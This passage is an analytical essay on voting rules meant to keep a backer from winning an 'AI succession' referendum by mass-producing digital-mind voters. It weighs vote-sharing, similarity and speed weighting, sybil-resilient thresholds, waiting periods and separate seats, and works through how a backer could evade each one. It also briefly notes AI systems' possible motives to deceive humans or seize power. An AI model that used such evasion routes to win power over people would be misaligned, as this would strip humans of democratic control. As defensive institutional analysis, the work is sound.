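Company law allows some shares to carry more votes than others. When Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, the new shares had one vote each, while its founders and other insiders held shares with ten. If founders own a tenth of a company's shares and have ten votes for each, they cast 100 votes for every 90 that everyone else casts. Many investment funds dislike such arrangements because founders can stay in charge after doing badly, but courts generally accept them.

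Cramphorn's directors also issued shares with ten votes each, and the court struck out the extra votes. Unlike Google's investors, who knew about the unequal votes and could pay less or invest elsewhere, Cramphorn's shareholders had bought under rules that gave every share one vote. The New York Stock Exchange similarly lets companies join with unequal votes, but does not let them issue super-voting shares later that reduce existing shareholders' voting power.

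So courts object to friendly share issues partly because directors are changing the balance of power after others have relied on it, and not just because influence is unequal. The humans in the opening case can make this complaint too, though it would be weaker if they had adopted one person, one vote knowing that companies could make minds and register them.

Advance notice does less to justify unequal votes among citizens than among shareholders. Investors choose to buy shares and can sell them, but most people are born into a country and cannot easily leave it. Likewise, a digital mind that starts life with a tenth of a vote has not agreed to that, even if the rule was public years before.

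## Voting rules that reduce the weight of copies

A country could let every digital mind vote but make each copy's vote worth less, much as a company can issue shares with different numbers of votes. The reduction might depend on the mind's ancestry, how closely it resembles other voters, how fast it runs or whether it was created legally.

In the country of 10 million humans, where 3 million favour AI succession and 7 million oppose it, a backer needs a bloc of 4,000,001 digital minds to win if every mind has one vote. That bloc would usually lose under the rules below, but a backer who knew the rule in advance could often get round it.

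### Sharing one vote among copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their own voting power with the copies. If there are n minds in total, counting the original, each has 1/n of a vote. Suppose the backer's bloc is one digital citizen and 4 million copies of it. Together they have one vote, so the proposal loses 7,000,000 to 3,000,001, and making more copies would not change the result.

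Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people would accept a rule reducing the weight of copies' votes for humans who could copy themselves at will, it may be acceptable for digital minds too. The case is strongest when a mind copies itself, because an exact copy remembers deciding to share the vote and has little reason to complain that it wasn't consulted. The case is weaker when a company makes the copy, since the copy has no memory of agreeing to this.

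How a vote is divided matters once copies make their own copies. Suppose Ada duplicates herself, and her copy Bea then makes 98 more. If all 100 get equal shares, Bea's copying cuts Ada's share from a half to a hundredth, so packing still works within the lineage. If each mind can divide only the share it already holds, Ada keeps her half.

Vote-sharing also gives thieves a way to take someone's vote. A thief who secretly made 999 copies of Ada and edited them to vote the other way would control 99.9 per cent of her vote. Hanson (2016) forecasts a society of emulated human minds, or "ems", in *The Age of Em*, and expects most of them to fear theft by copying. The law could protect Ada by sharing her vote only with copies she had authorised, but the stolen copies would then have no vote, through no fault of their own.

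Copies that lead separate lives for years have a growing claim to separate votes. A state could recognise this by raising each copy's weight from 1/n to 1 as it diverged from the original. If d measures how far the copies have diverged, from 0 to 1, the whole lineage has 1 + d(n − 1) votes. A backer could then win with just over 40 million copies that were each a tenth of the way to independence. Requiring full divergence before any increase would stop this, but somebody would have to decide what counts as full. Copies would also have to prove that they had diverged, whereas identical twins get separate votes without any such proof.

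Splitting an original's vote among its copies doesn't work when a company designs new minds that copy nobody, because the company has no vote to split. If each new design got a full vote, the company could produce 4,000,001 different designs. If the new minds had to share the votes of the employees who made them, a thousand engineers who already favoured succession would lose nothing by sharing. The same rule applied to humans would make parents share their votes with their children. Giving new designs no vote would stop the company, but it would also exclude minds that weren't built to influence politics.

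Lineages might also be very large. Hanson expects most wages in an em economy to go to the copies of about 1,000 original humans. If each lineage had one vote, most of the workforce might share about 1,000 votes, even if there were billions of workers.

### Weighting by similarity

Another rule would reduce a voter's weight according to how much they resembled everyone else. The electoral office would give each pair of voters a similarity score, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Each voter's weight would then be

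1/(the sum of that voter's similarity scores with all voters, including a score of 1 with themselves)

If the backer's 4,000,001 minds are identical and have nothing in common with humans, each has a weight of 1/4,000,001, so together they have one vote. Unlike vote-sharing, this rule doesn't need a record of who copied whom. It also covers a new design that a company runs millions of times.

The backer's obvious response is to keep every mind's support for succession and vary everything else, such as hobbies, accents and tastes in music. A group of n voters who all have similarity s with one another, and none with anyone else, has a total weight of

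n/(1 + (n − 1)s)

This is Kish's formula for correlated voters, with similarity in place of correlation. As before, the total cannot exceed 1/s, and this limit also applies to human voters. If any two humans have a similarity of 0.01, the 10 million humans have about 100 votes between them, with 30 for succession and 70 against. The backer needs about 40 votes and can get them from roughly 200 minds whose similarity is 0.02. These minds are twice as alike as humans are, but each keeps much more weight because there are so few of them.

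That result assumes the minds have nothing in common with humans. If they resembled humans and one another exactly as much as humans resemble each other, every voter would have equal weight and the backer would again need just over 4 million. So under this rule, a backer gains by building minds as unlike people as possible.

The votes of like-minded humans also lose weight, and those of the larger group lose more. Suppose the similarity score is based on opinions, and is 0.01 between any two people in the same camp and zero between people in different camps. The 7 million opponents and the 3 million supporters would then have almost exactly 100 votes each. A single mind that favoured succession and had nothing else in common with anyone could add one full vote and decide the result.

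Leaving political opinions out of the score would avoid this, but support for succession is the one trait the backer cannot vary. Without it, the score would depend entirely on traits the backer can vary freely.

A backer could also reduce its opponents' weight by building near-duplicates of them that disagreed only about succession. If the humans had nothing in common with one another, each duplicate would take half the vote of the person it copied and cast it the other way. Just over 4 million duplicates would be enough, but making them would require detailed scans of that many unwilling people.

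Even an honest office would struggle to apply the rule. With 14 million voters, there are about 98 trillion pairs to compare. The office would have to inspect the contents of every digital mind and find some equivalent way to inspect human brains.

### Weighting by speed or computing power

Hanson writes of emulated minds, or ems, that "One em one vote works badly, but speed-weighted voting seems feasible". He adds that speed-weighted voting would require intrusive monitoring. He is forecasting how ems might govern themselves, not proposing a rule for referendums that include humans.

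In a mixed electorate, the simplest version would give each human one vote and each digital mind v votes, where v is its speed relative to a human's. This would stop a backer from saving money by running its bloc slowly. At a hundredth of human speed, the 4,000,001 minds would have about 40,000 votes, and the proposal would lose by 7 million to 3.04 million.

If votes are weighted by speed, a backer could win with fewer minds by running them faster. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em (a brain emulation) is roughly proportional to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed, so the same hardware would provide about the same number of votes however the backer divided it. At 1,000 times human speed, 4,001 minds would be enough to win, and at a million times human speed, five would be enough. Hanson expects 1,000 times human speed to be typical. At that speed,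 10 million ems would have 10 billion votes, and the 10 million humans would have about 0.1% of the total.

One argument for the rule is that fast minds live through more between elections. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 4,000 years during a four-year term. Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time, not clock time, is the right measure of how much well-being a longer life adds. If influence should be proportional to what people have at stake, a fast mind has a case for more influence. But speed costs money, so the rule would let rich minds buy themselves votes without making copies.

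A cap of one vote per mind would remove that advantage while still reducing the weight of slow copies. The backer could still win by running 4,000,001 minds at human speed, so the cap would only stop it from winning with fewer minds.

A brain-sized mind may need hundreds of times as much computing power as a small mind running at the same speed. If votes are weighted by speed, the two minds count equally, so a backer could get far more votes from the same computing power by running small minds. Weighting votes by operations per second removes that advantage, but it also gives extra votes to minds that run on wasteful software. A backer with an efficient design could add pointless calculations to increase its minds' weight.

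Both versions need continuous measurement, since a mind can change speed by moving to different hardware. If the office checked only on polling day, backers would rent extra chips for that day. Bostrom and Shulman describe a less intrusive form of inspection, in which a digital inspector would have full access to a private computer, report only whether it had found a breach, and then discard its memories of the visit. The inspector's source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. People would still have to trust that it had seen all the hardware.

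### Lower weight for unlawful minds

Under Bostrom and Shulman's exception for illegally mass-produced copies, a state might give each copy a fraction u of a vote. The backer would then need more than 4 million divided by u copies to win. At a tenth of a vote each, 4,000,001 copies would have about 400,000 votes and lose, but just over 40 million would win. Any fixed fraction above zero only makes winning more expensive, while a weight of zero stops unlawful copies from affecting the result.

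Even then, the backer could make its minds lawfully. It could make them in a country with no limits on copying and move them in afterwards, or copy a licensed workforce that happened to support succession. It could also forge the records. The minds would have a reason to keep quiet about an offence, because they would lose their votes if it were discovered. To encourage reporting, a state could let minds that reported their maker keep full votes. But a backer willing to pay the fine would ask all 4,000,001 minds to report it, so none would lose any voting weight.

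Giving unlawfully created minds only a tenth of a vote penalizes minds that committed no offence. Suppose a firm has a permit for 1,000 copies of a digital accountant and makes 1,001. The last copy has the same abilities and interests as the others, but gets a tenth of a vote because of a mistake in the firm's paperwork. A fairer rule would transfer the maker's own vote to the unlawful minds, to be shared among them. This would work against an individual who made copies, but not against a company, which has no vote.

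### Rules that see only the totals

All four rules need information that a ballot does not contain, such as a voter's ancestry or speed. Computer scientists have studied how well a voting rule can work without such information. They call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from casting extra votes under other names.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every false-name-proof rule that treats all options alike and never gives anyone a reason not to vote. For two options, the most responsive of these rules chooses an option if every voter supports it and otherwise flips a fair coin.

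It takes only a few steps to see why. Suppose there is at least one voter on each side:

1. An extra yes vote must not raise the chance of a yes result, or an existing yes voter would gain by casting it under a false name.
2. It must not lower that chance either, or a new yes voter would do better by not voting.
3. So extra yes votes make no difference. By the same reasoning, neither do extra no votes.
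4. The chance is therefore the same as when each side has one vote. Since the rule treats the options alike, that chance must be one half.

The backer would have no reason to make copies under this rule. But it would not need them, because AI succession would have a 50 per cent chance even if only 30 per cent of the humans were in favour.

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, looked for a better rule when extra votes cost something. Let c be the cost of one extra vote, as a fraction of what winning is worth to a voter. If both sides have votes, the best rule lets the larger side win with probability

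1/2 + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1

When c is 0.15, for example, a 4–3 lead gives a 65 per cent chance of winning, and a 5–2 lead gives 95 per cent. Each extra vote adds at most c to the chance of winning, so it is never worth buying. In a large electorate, leads are usually big enough that the majority almost always wins.

But c would be tiny for a determined backer. If winning were worth $1 trillion to the backer and 4 million small minds cost $25 million, a lead of 4 million votes would give the opponents a 50.0025 per cent chance of winning. If the same number of brain-sized minds cost $18 billion, the chance would be 51.8 per cent. If a rule gave the majority a better chance than this, the backer would profit from creating minds.

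Supporters can also share the cost. The 3 million humans who favour succession could pay for 4 million small minds at about $8 each. Wagman and Conitzer found that a rule that also resists this kind of cost-sharing stays close to a coin flip even in a very large electorate. When c is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring a given option, the rule fails to choose the majority's option at least 40 per cent of the time.

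### Rules that favour the status quo

Conitzer's result applies to rules that treat all options alike. Shapiro and Talmon (2017), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, proposed treating the status quo as a special option that is always available. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, used this idea to stop fake voters, or sybils, from changing the status quo against the wishes of most genuine voters, while still letting genuine voters change it. They did not try to remove every incentive to add votes.

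If sybils make up a share σ of all voters, a proposal must win more than

1/2 + σ/2

of the votes. This covers the worst case, in which every sybil votes yes. If exactly half of the genuine voters also vote yes, the proposal gets σ + (1 − σ)/2, which equals 1/2 + σ/2 and is just short of passing.

If the office treats the backer's 4,000,001 minds as sybils, σ is about 29 per cent and the threshold about 64 per cent. The proposal needs more than 9 million votes and gets about 7 million. Extra copies don't help the backer, because each one adds one vote in favour and raises the number required by one. Succession can pass only if more than 5 million humans support it.

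The weakness is that sybils can block change. Each copy that votes no raises the number of yes votes required by one. With 5 million such copies, a proposal would fail even if all 10 million humans supported it. Genuine voters can overcome united opposition from sybils only when sybils are less than a third of the electorate. If sybils are a tenth of the electorate and all vote no, a proposal needs the support of about 61 per cent of genuine voters, which Shahaf and colleagues consider reasonable.

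Their rule assumes that every genuine voter takes part. Suppose only 4 million of the 10 million humans vote, still 70 per cent against succession, while all the copies vote for it. The proposal gets 65 per cent of the votes and passes the 64 per cent threshold. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) deals with low turnout by adding virtual votes for the status quo. In this example, 4 million virtual votes would defeat the proposal by 6.8 million to 5.2 million. The paper proves that no other rule offers a better balance between stopping sybils and letting genuine voters make changes when any of those voters might stay at home. However, the virtual votes mean that genuine voters who want a change need a larger majority.

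### When the extra voters are real

The mathematics of false-name-proof voting, in which no one can gain by voting under extra names, also applies to real minds, because a rule that uses only vote totals treats a false name and a person the same way. If creating more supporters would improve a backer's chances, the backer has the same incentive to create them whether they are false names or real minds. But if they are real minds, ignoring the extra votes would deny 4,000,001 persons a say.

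The guarantee against sybils is harder to apply to digital minds, because it protects the wishes of genuine voters, and real digital minds are genuine voters. If the office counts them as genuine, σ is zero, the threshold is a simple majority and the backer wins. To get the higher threshold, the office must treat the minds as fakes. Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating σ by checking a random sample of voters, but a sample of the backer's bloc would contain only genuine voters. The office would instead have to find out who made the minds and why.

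As with a frozen roll, a state could more easily defend the higher threshold for one irreversible decision than for every election. If the threshold applied to every election, the new minds could block changes but never help to pass them.

| Rule | Resistance to copying | Fairness to the copies | Ease of administration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote-sharing | Strong against copies of a voter, weak against new designs | Fair at first, but less so as copies diverge | Moderate, with a reliable record of copying |
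| Similarity weighting | Weak if makers can vary traits | Poor, and unfair to like-minded humans too | Very hard |
| Speed weighting | Stops cheap slow copies, but not a rich backer | Equal by time lived, unequal by person | Hard, because speeds change |
| Lower weight for unlawful minds | Strong only at zero weight, and not against lawful copying | Poor, because they pay for their maker's offence | Moderate if records are honest |
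| Coin flip unless unanimous | Complete, except that one new mind can break unanimity | Equal, but votes rarely matter | Very easy |
| Higher threshold for change | Strong against forced change, weak against blocking | Poor, because they can only block | Easy once the number of copies is known |

A state could combine vote-sharing for copies with a higher threshold to account for newly designed minds. It would have to set the threshold before the vote, and unless it also limited how many new minds could join the roll, it would not know how many a backer was about to register.

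## Rules on who may join the roll, and when

A state could also leave every vote at full weight and control who gets one. In the country of 10 million humans, 3 million of whom favour AI succession, its rules would have to stop a backer from registering 4,000,001 minds in time for the referendum.

### Limits on creation

Limiting the creation of digital minds has an advantage over shrinking or withholding their votes, because it doesn't take voting power from any mind that exists. Shulman and Bostrom suggest permits and bonds, which would affect a backer in different ways.

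With permits, the result depends on who gets them. If the state auctioned them, the backer could outbid everyone else. If instead each human gets one permit and uses it to make a mind that shares their opinion, the vote becomes 14 million against succession and 6 million for it, and support stays at 30 per cent. If people can sell their permits, the backer can win by buying just over 4 million from opponents of succession, even if the other opponents all use theirs. If those other opponents make no minds, just over 1 million is enough.

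A bond would have to cover the new mind's needs. Suppose a small mind costs $100 a year to run and the bond must cover 50 years. A backer creating 4 million minds would have to set aside $20 billion, whereas running them for only a week would cost about $8 million. The bond would also support the minds after the vote, but it would not deter a backer to whom winning was worth $1 trillion.

Schwitzgebel's suggestion of humanlike costs and delays is part of his Policy of Humanlike Design, which aims to make AI persons fit smoothly into existing institutions. If a digital population could double only every 20 years, one mind would take 440 years to become 4 million, compared with 22 hours if it doubled every hour. But slowing reproduction would not stop a company from building minds itself, so the law would have to limit manufacturers too.

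The main moral objection is that people should be free to have children. Shulman and Bostrom test vote-sharing rules by asking whether humans with the same powers would accept them, and that test works here too. A law could apply to everyone, for example by barring any person from creating more than ten others in a year. Humans would hardly notice it. The law would leave reproductive freedom mostly intact if that freedom matters because people want to raise children they care for, but would still infringe it if the reason is that the state should not decide who comes into existence.

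Bostrom and Shulman think that freedom of reproduction needs adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. The objection based on reproductive freedom is also stronger for a digital parent than for a company making 4 million voters, because the company is not starting a family. The philosopher Luke Roelofs discusses limits on AI persons' reproductive rights in an unpublished manuscript, and Schwitzgebel has written a reply.

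A backer could avoid one country's limits on creating digital minds by creating them in another. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that rules to slow AI development would probably need international agreement, since they might otherwise help the countries that ignored them. The same seems true of these limits. Bostrom and Shulman write that an organisation of selfless agents with shared goals could spread across several countries and survive the actions of any one of them.

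A country acting alone could refuse to register minds made abroad without a permit, but some of them might be refugees. In the podcast interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, host Luisa Rodriguez asks the philosopher whether AI systems could claim political asylum from countries that treat them badly. If they could, a backer might make 4 million minds in such a country and send them over as refugees.

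### Waiting periods

Schwitzgebel thinks eighteen years would be too long a wait for AI persons who are already mature adults. He considers seven years, which he describes as a typical wait before immigrants can apply for citizenship, but expects that this could still cause political chaos after a few election cycles. If the number of digital minds doubled every year, it would grow 128-fold in seven years, so at any time only one in 128 would have waited long enough to vote.

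Suppose a backer starts with 31,251 new minds, all loyal, and each mind makes one copy a year.

| Year | Minds in existence | Minds that can vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31,251 | 0 |
| 7 | 4,000,128 | 31,251 |
| 14 | About 512 million | 4,000,128 |

The waiting period delays the backer's victory from year 7 to year 14. In year 14, about 508 million minds are still waiting to join the roll, or 36 for every voter, human or digital.

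A cap on registrations would slow the backer further. If newcomers could add no more than 1 per cent to the roll each year, the backer would need 34 years to register 4 million minds, even if its minds took every new place. But clearing a queue of 508 million at that rate would take about 360 years.

A backer with enough hardware could make all 4,000,001 minds at once, wait seven years, and save money by pausing them until just before the vote. The law might prevent this by counting only the time a mind experiences, but a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience seven years in about two and a half days. The law would have to require seven calendar years, with the mind running at roughly human speed throughout.

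Such a wait gives the new minds time to hear other opinions. If a tenth of them turned against succession, the backer would need 5 million minds instead of 4 million. The wait also lets the electoral office give incumbents notice by publishing the number of minds waiting. The twelve-month wait in the Durham Act failed against corporations that planned ahead, but a published count would let humans plan too, for example by holding the referendum early. Humans could also lengthen the wait whenever a large group was about to qualify, which would amount to a ban.

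### A cut-off date for the succession vote

A cut-off date would stop later arrivals from voting on succession but let them vote on everything else, like the newcomers to New Caledonia who could vote in French national elections but not on independence.

If parliament announced the cutoff date in advance, backers would rush to make minds before it. Even a day's notice would be enough for a backer that could double its minds every hour. The cutoff should therefore be earlier than the announcement. But once backers expected this, they might make minds years ahead in case someone called a referendum.

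Choosing a cutoff date in the past can also decide the result, so neither side could trust the other to choose it. Suppose employers register 3 million digital workers in 2041 and 2 million more in 2042, and all of them come to favour succession. The proposal loses by 7 million votes to 6 million if the roll closes at the end of 2041, but wins by 8 million to 7 million if it closes a year later.

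The constitution could instead set the cutoff for the roll by formula, such as two years before anyone formally proposes the referendum. That would stop politicians from choosing a date after seeing the numbers. But a backer could create its digital minds, wait two years and then propose the referendum, so the formula would work much like a waiting period.

A cut-off date excludes later humans as well as later digital minds, but it affects digital minds sooner. A baby born the day after the date could not have voted for eighteen years anyway, while a digital mind might be an adult on its first day. If the referendum took place soon after the cut-off, recent immigrants would be the only humans excluded. Over time, the cut-off would exclude young adults too, as the 1974 census list for Western Sahara now does.

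If succession lost, its backer could ask for another referendum. A new cutoff date for joining the roll might let in all the digital minds made since the first cutoff. Keeping the old date would eventually favour digital minds, because they need not die of old age. If the roll closed with 10 million humans and 100,000 digital minds, nearly all the humans would be dead a century later, and the digital minds could decide the question almost alone. The roll would have to admit younger humans at some point, and it would then be hard to justify excluding younger digital minds.

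### Separate seats for digital minds

Some countries give each community a fixed share of parliament, whatever its size. Lebanon used to have six Christian members of parliament for every five Muslims, a ratio based on a 1932 census, the country's last. Muslims' complaint that the ratio no longer matched the population was one cause of the civil war that began in 1975. The settlement that ended the war gave each side half the seats.

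Suppose the country in the example reserves 80 of its parliament's 100 seats for humans and 20 for digital minds, and each group elects its members by proportional representation. A million digital minds already exist, and 40 per cent of them favour succession. The backer then adds its 4,000,001 digital minds.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human seats for succession | 24 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
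| Digital seats for succession | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Total for succession | 32 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

Succession still fails. Humans lose no influence, but the original million digital minds now have enough votes for only about 4 seats instead of 20, so they would have a good reason to support limits on copying.

The digital share must be small for this to work. If 30 per cent of humans favoured succession, a backer that won every digital seat could pass it when those seats made up more than 28.6 per cent of parliament. If human support rose to 45 per cent, just over 9 per cent would be enough.

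The country could instead have two chambers, one human and one digital, that must both approve any change. Succession could then not pass without the human chamber's consent, however many digital minds were copied. But a backer that controlled the digital chamber could veto any new limit on copying. The state would also have to decide where a human who had become a brain emulation should vote. Someone could pack the human electorate with copies of emulated humans if they stayed in it, but moving them to the digital one would take away their share of the human veto because of what their minds run on.

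The human veto might last forever. If the human population fell to 10,000 alongside 10 billion digital minds, a few thousand people could still block any law, and anyone who wanted a law blocked would need to win over only them. Bostrom and Shulman expect that AI could make institutions extremely stable, for example through "treaty bots" that enforce permanent treaties or constitutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such agreements could persist even if both parties came to regret them. The country could let the human chamber delay laws rather than veto them, as Britain did with the Lords in 1911, but this would only postpone succession.

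Humans given a fixed share of resources would still need some political protection. Shulman and Bostrom point out that under ordinary democratic principles, a large digital majority would control the system of property rights, so it could vote to take the humans' share.

### Letting only humans vote

If only humans could vote, the backer would gain no votes from its copies and would have to persuade more than 2 million human opponents instead.

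One argument for this rule is based on origin. *Personhood in the Intelligence Age* (Mostaque, 2026) calls personhood "a standing, not a score". It argues that newborns are persons without passing any test because they belong to a line that a community protects as its own. This argument would exclude the backer's minds however capable they were. But it conflicts with Bostrom and Shulman's principle that a being's moral status doesn't depend on how it came into existence, and it gives no reason why a community could not come to regard some digital minds as its own.

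Another argument is based on control. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that giving corporations the vote could give the people in charge of them several votes. Applied to digital minds, this argument repeats the equality complaint, and it applies mainly to minds that their maker still controls.

Shulman and Bostrom consider whether humans can justifiably favour their own community, as states do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. They reply that digital minds who work as administrators, advisers or factory workers may have closer ties to us than distant strangers do. They also ask whether discriminating against digital minds would be like racial supremacy. They accept that some digital minds may differ from humans in ways that justify different treatment, but do not think this applies to minds very similar to ours, such as brain emulations.

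The Future of Life Institute would avoid the conflict by not making such minds. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* quotes the institute's declaration that AI systems must not receive legal personhood and that nobody should design them to deserve it. If every developer complied, limiting the vote to humans would wrong no digital mind. But if one developer made minds that deserved personhood, the law would still deny it to them.

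We may not know which AI systems deserve the vote. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Full Rights Dilemma*, argues that treating doubtful cases as persons risks sacrificing human interests for nothing, while refusing to do so risks terrible wrongs against them. In a later post, *Debatable AI Persons*, he imagines systems with a 15 per cent chance of being persons. Full equality would mean rescuing two of them instead of one human, and giving them a path to citizenship and the vote. Limiting the vote to humans avoids sacrificing human interests to systems that aren't persons, but risks wronging any that are.

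Supporters of the rule could offer digital minds other protections. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for letting digital minds own property, make contracts and sue humans. They also see a case for a right to leave bad conditions permanently, so that nobody could reload a copy that had objected. To them, it seems that beings with moral standing should have political representation, but they think "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whoever copied themselves fastest. They propose no alternative voting rule and call for research into which rights would be desirable. More freedom might reduce AI systems' motives to deceive humans or seize power, but it could also make a takeover easier.

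Sebo distinguishes participants, who help to make decisions, from stakeholders, whose interests the participants must consider. If only humans could vote, digital minds would be stakeholders but not participants. He says that people already disagree about whether animals should be participants, and that AI systems might be easier to include in practice than animals because AI systems can use language.

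When Rodriguez asks how many votes connected minds should get, Sebo replies that it depends on whether voting is meant to find the truth or to count preferences. A few digital representatives might be enough to find the truth, but if the aim is to count preferences, a human-only vote leaves out 4 million of them. Sebo does not choose between these views. He doubts that democracy in its present form could work with copies of copies and no clear borders.

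A human-only franchise could also be unstable. If the country came to have a billion digital minds who ran its power stations and police, 10 million humans would be governing 100 times their number and relying on them to obey. Caviola and Saad suggest that digital minds might not make demands, because some may have no interest in politics and companies may train others not to claim rights. That might keep the peace, but silence produced by training is no more reliable than engineered consent. A single developer could also disturb that peace by building minds that wanted the vote.

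The rule also would not stop the owner of a billion obedient minds from dominating the country by other means. Bryson, who opposes legal personhood for any artefact, says allowing humans too much power would break justice and democracy too.

### Combinations and timing

Limits on creating digital minds make most of the other rules fairer. If the law held the growth of the digital population to 2 per cent a year, a million digital minds would become about 1.15 million during a seven-year wait to vote, instead of the 128 million that doubling every year would produce. About 13 per cent of digital minds would be waiting to vote at any time, instead of more than 99 per cent.

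Making copies share one vote would work well alongside separate seats for digital minds. If the backer's bloc consisted of 4,000,001 copies of one mind, they would have a single vote between them in an electorate of a million digital minds, so the backer could not win those seats. The backer could still win them by creating newly designed minds, unless limits on creation kept the numbers down.

A cut-off date for the succession vote works better if it is paired with a waiting period for ordinary elections, because minds created after the date would know when they could start voting in those elections. A human-only franchise works badly with unlimited creation of digital minds, because the number of excluded persons could grow without end. It is easier to defend as a temporary rule, with limits on creation and a stated condition for ending it.

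Limits on creating digital minds have to be in place before the minds are created. Once 4 million exist, a state can fine their maker, but it cannot undo their creation without killing them. A state can introduce a waiting period before voting later, for new minds, but applying it to minds that already vote would take away their right to vote. The formula for a cut-off date needs to be set before anyone can work out which date would favour which side.

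MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will be powerful. The United States and China, for example, might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share. Human supporters and opponents of succession might likewise agree on limits before either side knows which will be able to make more copies.

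But these humans, like the parties that agreed on New Caledonia's roll, would have little reason to protect outsiders, including digital minds that did not exist yet. A partial remedy is to ask whether humans who could copy themselves would accept the same rules. The agreement could also let digital minds vote on changing it later, but only if they had completed the waiting period and their makers had kept within the limits. Otherwise a backer could create enough digital minds to win a vote to change the rules.
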